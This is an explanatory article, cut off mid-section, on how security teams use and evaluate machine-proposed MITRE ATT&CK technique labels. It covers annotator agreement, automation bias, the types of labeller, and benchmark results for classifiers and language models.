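# Machine-proposed attack technique labels for security analysts: when they help, when they mislead, and how to oversee them

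## What technique labels are and how analysts use them

A technique label is an identifier, such as T1190, that links a piece of security text or data to one entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. MITRE, an American non-profit, builds the catalogue from observed attacks. Analysts attach these labels to sentences, whole reports, alerts, detection rules and records of software flaws, so that people who describe the same behaviour in different words give it the same label.

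Analysts still do most of this labelling by hand, according to *Constructing Multi-Label Hierarchical Classification Models for MITRE ATT&CK Text Tagging* (Crossman, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), a technical note from the bank JPMorganChase. But there is far too much for them to read. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) cites an IBM survey that found the average organisation receives 60,000 security blog posts a month. This volume explains the interest in labellers, which are programs that read the text and propose technique labels. They may use word-matching rules, a trained classifier or a large language model.

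### Where the labels come from

The security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts, does much of the work. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes four tiers of staff. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, sort incoming alerts. Tier 2 investigates whatever Tier 1 passes up, Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders, and Tier 4 manages the centre.

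A SOC learns about attacks on other organisations from threat reports, which are written accounts of an attack or an attacker. One example is the January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, a Polish national incident response team. It covers the sabotage of 29 December 2025, when attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers.

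The Polish report also mentions CVE-2024-2617. A CVE is a public record of one software vulnerability, whereas a technique is something an attacker does. This CVE describes a way to bypass the signature check on firmware updates for a Hitachi industrial controller. The attackers at the wind and solar farms logged in with a default account and uploaded corrupted firmware. They did not need the vulnerability, because none of the controllers that supported the signature check had it switched on. Analysts also attach technique labels to CVEs to record what an attacker could do with the vulnerability.

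### One action at three levels

Intruders were inside the heat and power plant's network months before the sabotage. CERT Polska wrote that the plant's monitoring software detected "a likely credential-theft attempt involving a memory dump of the LSASS process". LSASS is a Windows process that handles logins. After a user logs on, it keeps passwords, or scrambled forms of them, in memory. Someone with administrator rights can copy that memory to a file and extract the credentials later. ATT&CK has a label for this action at each of its three levels.

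| Level | Entry | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic (the goal) | Credential Access, TA0006 | The attacker wants account names and passwords |
| Technique (the method) | OS Credential Dumping, T1003 | The attacker takes them from the operating system |
| Sub-technique (a narrower method) | LSASS Memory, T1003.001 | The attacker takes them from the memory of LSASS |

The same intruders also dumped credentials in other ways. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), the catalogue's page on the campaign, labels the theft of Windows registry files that hold account data as T1003.002, and the theft of ntds.dit, the domain controller's whole account database, as T1003.003. T1003 alone would be correct for all three actions but less specific. Some labellers omit sub-techniques by design. *CTI2TTP* (2026), for example, includes a prompt that instructs the language model to propose only techniques.

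### From sentence to decision

*SynthCTI* (Ruiz-Ródenas, Pujante Sáez and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team uses a labeller. The labeller proposes one technique label for a sentence, and an analyst validates it. The team then uses the label to rank threats, choose defences, and update its internal databases or the platforms where organisations share intelligence.

This is the workflow they intend for their classifier. They tested it on sentences with known labels, but did not test it with analysts. Their overview of the system is also less strict about involving a person, since it allows "automated workflows" to take over once the techniques are known. A team could use the classifier without the validation step.

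Suppose a labeller proposes T1003.001 for the LSASS sentence. The analyst opens the ATT&CK entry, MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), compares its section on LSASS memory with the sentence, and accepts the label.

Analysts can use the entry to rank threats. It lists many groups and campaigns that have used the technique, including APT28 and Sandworm Team. If several of the attackers that worry an organisation are listed, the organisation gives the technique higher priority. The shared code makes it possible to count these attackers, because authors describe the same technique in different words. One writes that attackers took a memory dump of LSASS and another that they ran procdump against lsass.exe, so a search for either phrase would miss the other.

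MITRE's entry also lists seven mitigations, including Credential Guard, a feature that Microsoft introduced with Windows 10 to protect stored login secrets. The entry's detection strategy is to watch for an unusual process that opens lsass.exe with full access and then writes out a memory dump. A SOC with no such rule has found a gap in its detection. Analysts find these defences through the label, and Haque and colleagues point out that when a labeller misses a technique, the organisation may miss the matching defences too.

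The Polish case also shows how a label enters a database. Less than three months after CERT Polska's report came out, MITRE created a public page on the campaign that listed T1003.001, with a one-line note that the attackers had attempted to dump credentials using LSASS. The campaign now also appears among the examples under T1003.001, where it counts toward any ranking built from them. CERT Polska had called the attempt *likely*. MITRE's note, which also draws on a second source, omits that word, and the identifier alone doesn't show that the dumping was only an attempt. A wrong label would enter the database and the rankings just as easily.

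### Why the task is hard

The catalogue is big. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the Enterprise part of ATT&CK, which covers ordinary corporate systems, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. A labeller that uses both of the lower levels therefore chooses among 706 labels, and there are separate catalogues for mobile devices and industrial control systems. (The Polish attacks needed labels from the industrial one too.)

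Some of those labels are also very similar. *SoK* (Büchel, Paladini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who changes the Windows Registry, the system's central store of settings. This is labelled T1112, Modify Registry, but if the attacker changes a particular key so that a program starts whenever someone logs on, T1547.001 applies. The labels differ in the attacker's purpose, which even an expert may not be able to tell from a single sentence.

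More than one label is often right. Just before the LSASS dump, the intruders at the Polish plant placed an encoded ZIP archive on a server and decoded it with certutil, a utility built into Windows. CERT Polska describes this in one sentence, but MITRE gives it two labels, T1027.013 for the encoded file and T1140 for the decoding. A classifier that returns one label per sentence, as in *SynthCTI*, would miss at least one of them. Of 486 threat scenarios that security specialists at JPMorganChase had written and labelled with tactics, Crossman and colleagues counted 180 with more than one.

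Examples of many techniques are also scarce. Haque and colleagues worked with a collection of reports on three large attack campaigns, in which 55 of the 82 techniques appeared five times or fewer. They judged it unsafe to train on this data and used another collection instead, but it lacked 17 of the techniques they needed. For those, they added three samples per technique from ATT&CK's website.

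Ruiz-Ródenas and colleagues used a language model to write extra training sentences for the rarer techniques, and their classifiers improved. But T1200 had only four real examples, and 30 of the 128 sentences generated for it named the same criminal group, DarkVishnya, which appeared in just one of those four. A classifier trained on the generated sentences could learn to recognise the group's name instead of the behaviour.

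Finally, the catalogue changes over time. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Defense Evasion was the most common tactic in the data behind the JPMorganChase models, with 2,642 of 14,405 sentences. Those models follow an older version of ATT&CK, so unless they are updated, they will keep proposing a tactic that no longer exists.

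### Precision and recall

Suppose a labeller reads a threat report and proposes 10 technique labels. Experts have already assigned the report 12 labels, called the reference labels, and 6 of the labeller's 10 are among them.

- Precision is the share of proposed labels that are right: 6 / 10 = 60%.
- Recall is the share of right labels that the labeller proposed: 6 / 12 = 50%.

Four labels are wrong and six are missing. A team can usually improve either precision or recall by accepting a lower value of the other. If the same labeller proposed 20 labels and got 9 right, recall would rise to 75% and precision would fall to 45%.

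Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single figure, F1, which is their harmonic mean. For the first set of 10, F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each technique, so a technique with four examples counts as much as one with four hundred. Results can differ a good deal depending on the measure. In one of the tests by Ruiz-Ródenas and colleagues, before they added synthetic sentences, a classifier called SecureBERT labelled 72% of sentences correctly but had a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

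An analyst reviewing the output can spot the four wrong labels because they appear next to text that contradicts them. The six missing labels are harder to find, because the analyst has to read the report as if there were no labeller.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. For example, the labeller might propose T1003.003, the theft of the ntds.dit database, for the LSASS sentence. The analyst sees a familiar number and a plausible name and accepts the label, even though the sentence names LSASS. The SOC then checks its defences against the wrong kind of theft.

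An analyst makes an omission error by missing something the machine did not flag. Suppose the labeller proposes nothing for the sentence about certutil. An analyst who reads only the highlighted sentences never adds T1140, and nobody asks whether the SOC would notice an intruder using certutil to decode a file.

Both are errors made by a person working with a machine, and they are separate from the labeller's own mistakes. The four wrong labels in the count above become commission errors only if somebody accepts them. An overlooked technique is not always a case of automation bias, because people also miss things when they work without software. To attribute missed techniques to the labeller, an experimenter has to show that analysts would have done better without it.

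### Labels and verdicts

Habibzadeh and colleagues describe how analysts sort alerts by marking each one as interesting, in which case they pass it up for investigation, or as not interesting, meaning a false positive. This is a verdict, a judgement that an alert or email is malicious or benign, whereas a technique label is a judgement about which behaviour the alert or email shows.

The alert about LSASS at the Polish plant could have had both a technique label and a verdict, and the label does not determine the verdict. MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2017), the entry for the broader technique, notes that professional security testers may use several of the same tools as attackers. If the plant had hired testers that week, the right verdict on the alert might well have been "benign". The rule that raised it could still have carried the label T1003.001, because the behaviour was the same.

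This matters because most experiments that gave machine advice to security analysts have tested verdicts. An analyst who doubts the verdict "malicious" has one alternative, while one who doubts T1003.001 has 705 and may accept the suggestion just to avoid the search. A label can also be partly right, as T1003 is for the LSASS sentence, but a yes-or-no verdict cannot. Missing labels are also harder to spot than missing verdicts, because every alert in the queue needs a verdict, but nobody knows in advance how many labels a threat report should have. If analysts follow wrong verdicts in an experiment, there is good reason to expect them to follow some wrong labels too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

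## Setting the standard: how far experts agree on the right label

Precision and recall measure a labeller against reference labels, but the experts who assign those labels don't always agree. If two competent analysts label the same sentence differently, a labeller that proposes one of their labels is marked right or wrong depending on whose label the tester used.

### Building reference labels

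A team first has to choose the unit to label, which is usually a sentence but can also be a whole report or an alert. This choice changes how much analysts appear to agree. Suppose one analyst marks only the fourth sentence of a report as T1059, Command and Scripting Interpreter, and another marks only the ninth. They disagree about both sentences but give the report as a whole the same label.

Sentence labels show which words support each technique, but a single sentence may not give enough context to choose a label. The annotators for *CTI2TTP* therefore saw the three sentences on either side of the one they were labelling.

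CVEs need their own labeling rule because one vulnerability can enable a chain of actions. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) follows a scheme from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense that separates the technique used to exploit the vulnerability, its direct result, and whatever that result then enables. Without the scheme, one analyst might record only the exploitation technique and another only the results.

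The team also has to settle on one version of ATT&CK. When Lange, Müller and colleagues (2024) published *AnnoCTR*, their set of labelled threat reports, the Enterprise catalogue had 193 techniques. By October 2026 it had 227. MITRE also replaces some entries with others, so *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* uses MITRE's record of these replacements to convert old identifiers to version 19.1. This conversion doesn't help when MITRE has added a technique that fits an old sentence better than its current label, so somebody has to reread the sentence.

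Analysts can also differ in how specific they make a label. The annotators for *CTI2TTP* recorded only techniques, even where a sub-technique was the closest match. Das, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, chose the most specific label that the report supported and otherwise used the technique. Either rule works if everybody follows it. If one analyst labels the LSASS sentence from the Polish power plant T1003 and another labels it T1003.001, a program that compares identifiers will count a disagreement, although both analysts read the sentence the same way.

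Once those choices are made, at least two people label the same material independently. *CTI2TTP* describes this process in unusual detail. Its three annotators first had to label 30 example sentences with at least 80% accuracy. They received a 20-page guideline and practised on five reports, and anyone whose labels differed too much from an agreed answer got feedback before continuing. Two of them then labelled each of the 150 reports without seeing each other's work.

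When the two disagreed, the third annotator decided and had to cite the passage in MITRE's description that supported the decision. To check for drift, annotators relabelled 5% of their own earlier sentences midway through the project, and each queue contained 15 sentences with known answers. If an annotator got fewer than 85% of those right, others reviewed the whole batch.

A team should keep the two original labels along with the final one and the reason for it. Many datasets hold only the final label, so a tester can't tell whether the original labels matched or a third person decided.

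### Cohen's kappa

The usual measure of agreement between two labellers is Cohen's kappa. Suppose analysts A and B read 100 sentences and decide whether T1003 applies to each.

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 20 | 8 |
| A says no | 7 | 65 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 sentences, so their raw agreement is 0.85. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. A says yes to 28% of the sentences and B to 27%. If they answered at random at those rates, they would both say yes to 0.28 × 0.27 = 0.076 of the sentences and both say no to 0.72 × 0.73 = 0.526. These add up to a chance agreement of about 0.60.

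Kappa takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved above chance:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a big difference for rare techniques, which are absent from almost every sentence. Suppose A and B check 100 sentences for one technique. Both say yes to one sentence, each says yes to two that the other rejects, and both say no to the remaining 95. They agree on 96% of all the sentences but on only one of the five that either of them labelled, and kappa is only 0.31.

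Researchers often describe their results using a scale from 1977, on which a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 counts as "substantial". That term is generous, since the 0.62 in the first example qualifies even though the analysts agreed on only 20 of the 35 sentences to which at least one of them said yes.

### How often people assign the same label

In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports using the 211 techniques in ATT&CK 17.1, without sub-techniques. Two of the researchers divided the reports between them, so most sentences initially had only one labeller. The team then measured agreement on a random sample of 195 sentences.

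Because agreement was poor, they reviewed 981 sentences again, almost half of the set. They then rechecked 98 of these and settled the remaining conflicts in a meeting. Afterward, mean kappa was 0.68 across the 114 techniques they had found. Kappa reached their threshold of 0.7 for 65 techniques and fell short for the other 49.

The mean is probably higher than two analysts would achieve at a first attempt, because it was measured after a round of corrections. The scores for individual techniques are also unreliable, because 56 of the 114 techniques occur five times or fewer in the whole set. A technique with five occurrences would appear about once in every two samples of 195 sentences, which is far too rarely to measure agreement on it.

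The annotators for *CTI2TTP* reached an average kappa of 0.76 before anyone resolved their disagreements. This figure is firmer because two people labelled every report. But the annotators had passed a test, studied a long guideline and practised together, and they didn't have to choose between sub-techniques. Analysts in a SOC that skips that preparation would probably agree less.

In both of these projects, annotators worked through a fixed list of sentences. In *CTI-HAL* (Della Penna, Natella and colleagues, 2025), annotators had to find the relevant passages themselves, which is closer to what an analyst does with a new report. On 12 reports about the hacking group APT29, two annotators averaged 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement.

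However, the calculation covered only the passages that both people had marked. In one report, the first annotator made 22 annotations and the second made 19. Under the most generous of three methods for matching the text, 12 pairs of annotations covered the same passage, and 9 of those pairs also named the same technique. The other 10 annotations by the first person and 7 by the second had no counterpart. The alpha for this comparison was a respectable 0.69 because the calculation excluded those 17 annotations.

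Lange and colleagues did count techniques that only one person had found. Their main annotator was a graduate student who had interned at a cybersecurity group. A professional with five years' experience also labeled nine of the reports, and the researchers compared the two lists for each one. The average F1 was 54%. At that score, two people who each listed ten techniques for a report would have five or six in common.

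The professional had no time for extended training, and Lange and colleagues think more training would have raised the figure. They are probably right. But plenty of organisations also hand ATT&CK to an experienced analyst without a guideline, and for them 54% may be the more realistic number. (It can't be set beside a kappa of 0.68 as if the two were on one scale, because F1 makes no correction for chance.)

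### Judging a label that already exists

Das and colleagues instead drew 25 reports at random from the 150 they had already labelled. Two cybersecurity researchers independently marked each of the 147 technique labels in those 25 reports as supported, partially supported or unsupported, according to whether it fitted MITRE's definition.

The researchers gave the same answer for 132 of the 147 labels, or 90%. Their weighted kappa was 0.67, with a disagreement between "supported" and "unsupported" counted four times as heavily as one between neighbouring answers. Kappa is much lower than 90% because it corrects for chance agreement, which was likely to be high when each researcher marked 119 labels as supported.

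After discussing their differences, the team dropped 9 labels and changed 25. So almost a quarter of the labels in the sample needed correction, even though people had assigned them carefully by hand.

Experts who accept the same proposed label might not have chosen the same label themselves. An analyst who assigns a label has to notice the behaviour and then search a catalogue of hundreds of entries, while a judge compares one passage with one definition and already has the proposed answer in view. For example, two judges might both accept T1112, Modify Registry, for a change that makes a program start at logon, although one of them would have chosen T1547.001, Registry Run Keys / Startup Folder, without the suggestion. Judges who see only existing labels also can't report a missing one.

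An analyst who reviews a labeller's suggestions mostly judges existing labels, so the 0.67 figure is more relevant to that work than the figures for assigning labels. But a SOC can't tell from it how many of a labeller's mistakes its analysts would catch, because most of the 147 labels were right and a labeller may make quite different mistakes from the people who assigned them.

A review can also cover missing labels. For *CTI2TTP*, three annotators went through 21 of the 150 reports in TRAM, a widely used set of labelled sentences that covers 50 common techniques. They could keep, remove or query each existing label and add new ones. They did not see any automated labeller's output, so that its suggestions could not sway them.

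They found labels on sentences that gave only background or described ordinary system activity. They also found sentences that clearly described a technique but had no label, typically because the writer had paraphrased it. Their kappa was 0.74, but this covers only the cases that went to a joint session, so it is hard to compare with the other figures.

The errors in TRAM also show why a high kappa does not guarantee correct labels. The annotators traced many of the missing labels to a first pass that had relied on keywords. Two people who label every sentence containing an expected keyword, and no others, will agree almost perfectly and make the same errors.

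### The Erlangen studies

The expert studies all used written reports, in which somebody has already worked out what the attacker did. In *How Hard Is It to Speak ATT&CK?*, a poster from the Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) in Germany, Savchenko describes a class exercise in which computer science students started from the digital traces of an attack. It involved 23 students in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 8 in 2025. They recognised about 80% of the attacker's procedures, the concrete steps in an attack, but misclassified about two thirds of what they had found when they mapped it to ATT&CK techniques.

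One of the procedures is a PowerShell command built on Get-PSDrive. It lists the drives on a Windows computer, keeps those that point to a location on the network, and prints the locations. T1135, Network Share Discovery, is the obvious label, since the output is a list of shared folders on other machines. But the command finds only shares that the computer is already connected to, so an analyst who fully understands it could still argue for T1049, System Network Connections Discovery.

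Consistent with this, the students were much better at working out what had happened than at finding the expected code. But their results are a poor guide to how often professionals make mistakes, because the groups were small, students have had less practice with the catalogue, and the two-thirds figure depends on an answer key. If the key lists only one label for a command like this one, some of the "misclassified" answers may be reasonable.

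A follow-up study aims to test practitioners. FAU's *Help us understand how ATT&CK techniques are interpreted in practice* tells them that there are "no strictly correct answers", and the researchers treat variation between analysts as something to study, not as error.

One task in FAU's *Study survey* concerns a trading software company's website. Attackers had hidden a frame in the site to exploit visitors, and two months later the site was delivering a tampered version of the company's software. Participants choose a technique and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The case is well chosen because Drive-by Compromise fits the hidden frame, while Supply Chain Compromise fits the tampered software. The survey also asks how much detail practitioners need in their own work. The team was still recruiting in May 2026 and had posted no results, so the student figures are the only ones available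 from FAU so far.

### When a labeller's "error" is a fair reading

Written rules can remove some disagreements. The annotators for *CTI2TTP* often disagreed on how to label sentences that described two actions, such as stealing credentials and then moving to another machine, because they differed on which action was the main one. A rule to label both would settle these cases.

Rules are harder to write for sentences that only imply a technique. If a report mentions that attackers took data out of the network but not how, some annotators will choose the most likely technique and others will leave the sentence unlabeled. Both policies are defensible, but leaving it unlabeled seems safer when the labels will be stored in a database, because a guess there looks the same as an observation.

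Whether a labeller's answer counts as correct can depend on the labelling policy. In one of the sentences that Ryan and colleagues labelled, investigators "assess with high confidence that the delivery was via email". The reference label is Phishing. A language model proposed no label, and Ryan and colleagues counted this as a failure to infer phishing from email delivery. If the policy had required explicit support for each label, proposing none would have been correct.

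Another sentence describes a tool that turns off Microsoft Defender through the Local Group Policy Editor. The reference labels are Impair Defenses and Domain Policy Modification. The second label looks doubtful because a local policy governs a single computer, not a whole domain. The model proposed Modify Registry, which counted as wrong even though Windows stores such policy settings in the registry. However, the model missed Impair Defenses and added another technique that has little to do with the sentence.

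Many errors would be wrong under any reasonable labeling rule. For example, when attackers "staged" ransomware on a set of machines, a different model proposed Data Staged, a technique for gathering stolen data before sending it out.

Some pairs of MITRE techniques, such as the two registry labels that Büchel and colleagues compare, can both fit the same behaviour, so analysts can't use the definitions to choose between them. A team needs its own rule for these pairs, for example that T1547.001 takes precedence over T1112. Malware that writes itself to the Run key to survive a reboot would then always get T1547.001. Copying the label from a security product doesn't solve the problem, because vendors also label the same behaviour differently.

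If no rule resolves a disagreement, the team can record a coarser label. Analysts who agree that an attacker dumped credentials but disagree about where the credentials came from can record the parent technique, T1003. If the competing labels belong to different techniques, the team can record only the tactic.

Haque and colleagues found that a third of labellers' misclassifications were between similar techniques, and that in about 79% of those cases the two techniques shared a tactic. A tactic label could therefore have been right for about a quarter of all the misclassifications. But a tactic label is much less useful. The Credential Access tactic, for example, covers everything from memory dumps to password guessing, which require very different defences.

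The original annotators' labels are also useful when a team tests its labeller. Suppose 30 of 100 suggestions differ from the final reference labels, but 12 of those 30 match the label one of the two annotators first chose. The team should recheck those 12, because the solution for some may be a clearer rule rather than a better labeller. The other 18 match neither annotator's label, so the team should start with them when looking for real faults.

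## Choosing and testing a labeller

A team that has reference labels can compare labellers before adopting one. The main kinds work differently, and a team that knows how a labeller works can predict many of its mistakes.

### How the main kinds work

The simplest kind ranks techniques by how closely their official descriptions resemble the text. It uses an embedding model, which turns a passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The labeller does this once for every technique's name and description. When a new text arrives, the labeller embeds it too and compares its list with each stored one, usually by cosine similarity:

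cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. The labeller sorts the techniques by this value and shows the top few.

Similarity ranking needs no labelled examples and runs on an ordinary computer. If MITRE adds a technique, the team only has to embed one more description. But threat reports and catalogue entries often use different words. *CTI2TTP* gives the example of malware that writes itself to the Run registry key to survive reboots. The right technique is T1547, Boot or Logon Autostart Execution, but the sentence is worded more like the entry for Modify Registry. Similarity ranking also returns a top five even when the text describes no attack.

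Older labellers use rules. A rule might propose T1112 when the verb "modify" has the object "Windows Registry". An analyst can see why a rule proposed a label, but whoever writes the rules has to anticipate every phrasing.

A fine-tuned classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Its developers start with a general language model such as RoBERTa and add one output for each technique. The classifier converts each output z into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), so an output of 0.94 becomes a score of 0.72. Several techniques can score high at once. During training, the program adjusts the model to bring the scores closer to the reference labels. The trained classifier then proposes every technique that scores above a threshold, often 0.5.

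Such a classifier takes little compute to run, since a single pass through a small model scores every technique. The main expense is the expert labels needed to train it. It cannot propose a technique missing from its training data, and it is usually weak on techniques with few examples. When MITRE splits or adds a technique, somebody has to label new examples and retrain the model.

A large language model can label a text directly when prompted to list the ATT&CK techniques in it. This requires no training, and the model can propose any technique in the catalogue. In *CTI2TTP*, GPT-4o took six or seven seconds per report and cost one or two cents at July 2026 prices. Running a big model locally is slower. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, needed about 1.4 minutes per CVE to run a 122-billion-parameter model on two high-end graphics processors.

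*CTIFoundry* (2026) describes two errors that dominate unchecked ATT&CK labelling by language models. One is to read defensive advice, such as "enforce MFA", as something the attacker did. The other is to miss behaviour that a report describes only by its outcome, such as "encrypts files", which should be labelled T1486, Data Encrypted for Impact.

A model can also recognise the technique but write the wrong identifier. Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) saw this error in all the models they tested for *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*. When they added the full list of identifiers and names to the prompt, seven open models included the right technique in their top five suggestions more often, by 6.4 percentage points on average. Checking only whether an identifier exists would miss this error, because the wrong identifier usually belongs to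 another real technique.

Another kind of labeller combines similarity ranking with a language model. It first retrieves the technique descriptions closest to the text, often five of them, and adds them to the prompt. The prompt therefore contains MITRE's current definitions, even if the model was trained before they came out. But retrieval can easily miss the right technique. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved retrieval for malware reports, raising the share of reference labels that appeared among the retrieved candidates from 31.6% to 47.9%, which still left out more than half.

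The model may also accept a candidate just because it is in the prompt. She and colleagues looked at one report on the njRAT worm, which had 21 reference labels. With a direct prompt, a language model found 5 of them and added 3 wrong ones. With retrieval, it found only 3 and added 12 wrong ones, although it recognised two more of the broader parent techniques. One report can't show how often this happens, but it shows that more information in the prompt can make the output worse.

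### Comparisons on sentences

Büchel and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They reviewed 40 earlier works, most of which had used their own data and label sets, and rebuilt the 16 underlying methods to test them under the same conditions. They tested on AnnoCTR and the TRAM sentences, which they call TRAM2.

In closed-set tests, the labeller's developers know in advance which techniques can appear. Fine-tuned classifiers and language models did best in these tests. Ryan and colleagues cite the comparison's top F1 scores as 0.71 on TRAM2 and 0.63 on AnnoCTR, both from fine-tuned classifiers.

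In the open-set tests, any ATT&CK technique could appear and nobody could tune the labeller to the test data. All the methods got worse as the number of possible techniques grew, and the old rule-based approach performed best. Büchel and colleagues concluded that no method was reliable enough to run without people. They suggested a rule-based labeller with high recall as an analyst's assistant, and a fine-tuned classifier where the set of techniques is known and fixed.

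The comparison by Büchel and colleagues doesn't show that rules beat today's larger language models, because it used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The model sometimes got stuck in a loop and listed every ATT&CK identifier, which raises recall and ruins precision.

*CTI2TTP*, however, found that TTPDrill, a rule-based system from 2017, averaged only 4% precision and 36% recall on whole reports. An analyst would have to reject about 24 of its suggestions for every correct one. Its average F1 was 7%, against 58% for a single GPT-4o prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The rule-based pipelines that Büchel and colleagues built may well be better than TTPDrill, but a team should check the precision of any "high-recall" assistant before giving it to analysts.

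In June 2026, Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models with 8 to 236 billion parameters on their 2,076 sentences. Each prompt listed all 211 techniques, and over a third of the sentences described none of them. The best model, DeepSeek-V2.5, had a micro-F1 of 0.22. Micro-F1 pools all the labels before calculating precision and recall, so common techniques count for more than rare ones. Nearly four in five of the model's labels were wrong, and it missed more than three quarters of the right ones.

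The weaker models failed in different ways. Gemma 3 12B proposed far too many labels, and only about one in ten was right. GPT-OSS 20B proposed so few that it found at most 4% of the techniques. Larger models tended to score higher, but adding worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning or changing the temperature (how random the output is) made no statistically significant difference overall.

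Retrieval helped more than any of these changes. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.32 with it and at most 0.21 without it. This is stronger evidence for retrieval than the njRAT case because it comes from the whole set of sentences.

These scores are low, but the models were from 2024 and 2025, and Ryan and colleagues had compressed them to 4 bits per parameter, which saves memory and can reduce accuracy. The results are a warning for a team that plans to run an older open model on its own hardware, but they are not the limit of what a 2026 model can do.

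### Extraction from whole reports

Most of the newest work gives the labeller a whole report, as an analyst would. The pipeline in *CTI2TTP* divides the job into four steps:

1. A language model lists each separate attacker action in the report.
2. A word-matching program finds the passage of up to five sentences that best supports each action.
3. The model proposes five techniques for each action.
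4. The model compares each proposal with the passage and MITRE's definition, and scores the support from 0 to 1. The pipeline keeps proposals that score at least 0.7.

On 150 reports, the pipeline raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 58% to 87%. Removing the first step lowered recall from 95.5% to 76.3%, and removing the last lowered precision from 82.2% to 55.6%. For the 66 rarest techniques, which each appeared in fewer than five reports, F1 was 72.6% with the pipeline and 30.8% with the single prompt.

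But the improvement depended heavily on the model, as these F1 scores show:

| Model | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 62.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 57.9% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 58.0% |

The pipeline raised GPT-4o's score by 29 points and four other models' scores by between 6 and 13, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's. GPT-4o ranked only fourth of the six with a single prompt, so its high score with the pipeline is probably due partly to prompts and a threshold that suit it. A team using the pipeline with another model should expect a score closer to 70% than 87%, even without asking for sub-techniques.

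The pipeline makes about 48 model calls per report, takes 92 seconds and costs 23 cents. Processing 10,000 reports costs about $2,300, compared with $110 for the single prompt. For a team that reads a few dozen reports a day, the cost is trivial.

*ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) uses several language models with different roles. Each reads the whole report and proposes labels. The system accepts any label that all the models propose. For every other label, the models write arguments for and against it, and a formula combines the strength of the arguments into a decision. Replacing this debate with a single check by one model lowered F1 by up to 15 points.

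ARBITRA's developers compared it with GPT-5.5, which read the full report in one pass, and with the best sentence-level pipeline from Büchel and colleagues. On TRAM2, ARBITRA beat the older pipeline on all three measures. GPT-5.5 did not, even though it is much newer than the pipeline, so upgrading the model does not guarantee an improvement on every measure.

She and colleagues tested their system on 610 public malware reports. It beat 11 alternatives, but its macro-F1 was only 0.310 for exact identifiers and 0.386 for parent techniques. Much of the gap between these scores and the 87% in *CTI2TTP* could come from the tests themselves, which used different reports and reference labels. *CTI2TTP* also calculates F1 for each report and then averages over reports, even though it calls the result "macro-F1".

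### Stronger models

Lupinacci and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, a model from June 2026, on records of system activity instead of reports. They ran 347 simulated attacks on Linux computers from Atomic Red Team, a public library in which every test belongs to one ATT&CK technique. They recorded the programs and commands that ran, condensed each recording, and asked models for five ranked suggestions.

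Sonnet 5 had the right technique in its top five 90.9% of the time and the exact sub-technique 74.8% of the time. The best open model tested locally, GPT-OSS 120B with retrieval, scored 66.6% and 46.3%. Retrieval gave Sonnet 5 no measurable benefit, probably because it had already learned the catalogue well.

A team can't expect 90.9% on threat reports, because each simulated attack had only one right technique and the model had five attempts at it. These conditions make a large difference. GPT-OSS 120B's best micro-F1 in the sentence test by Ryan and colleagues was only 0.20. The 24-point gap between Sonnet 5 and the best local model is more informative, because both worked from the same recordings. It is also roughly what an organisation loses if its data are too sensitive to send to an outside provider. Models have continued to improve since June, so newer ones may score higher than Sonnet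 5.

Agreement between several models is weaker evidence than it looks, because better models can still make the same mistakes. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) gave three models 45 reports from a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a suspicious file and records what it does. The models found most of the labelled techniques, but all three missed T1036 (Masquerading), which covers malicious files made to look legitimate, even though 21 of the reports had that label. For ten techniques, every model missed the technique in some reports that had it and proposed it in others that didn't.

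### The CIRCL classifier

*Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* describes a classifier that CIRCL trained to propose techniques for software vulnerabilities. It deserves a detailed look because its scores seem to contradict each other. CIRCL used 1,207 expert-labelled CVEs, 1,086 for training and 121 for testing. It reduced sub-techniques to their parent techniques and dropped any technique with fewer than five training examples, which left 57 techniques.

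The classifier is meant to give analysts a shortlist, so its main measure is recall@k. For one CVE, this is the share of the reference labels that appear among the top k suggestions:

recall@k = reference labels in the top k / all reference labels

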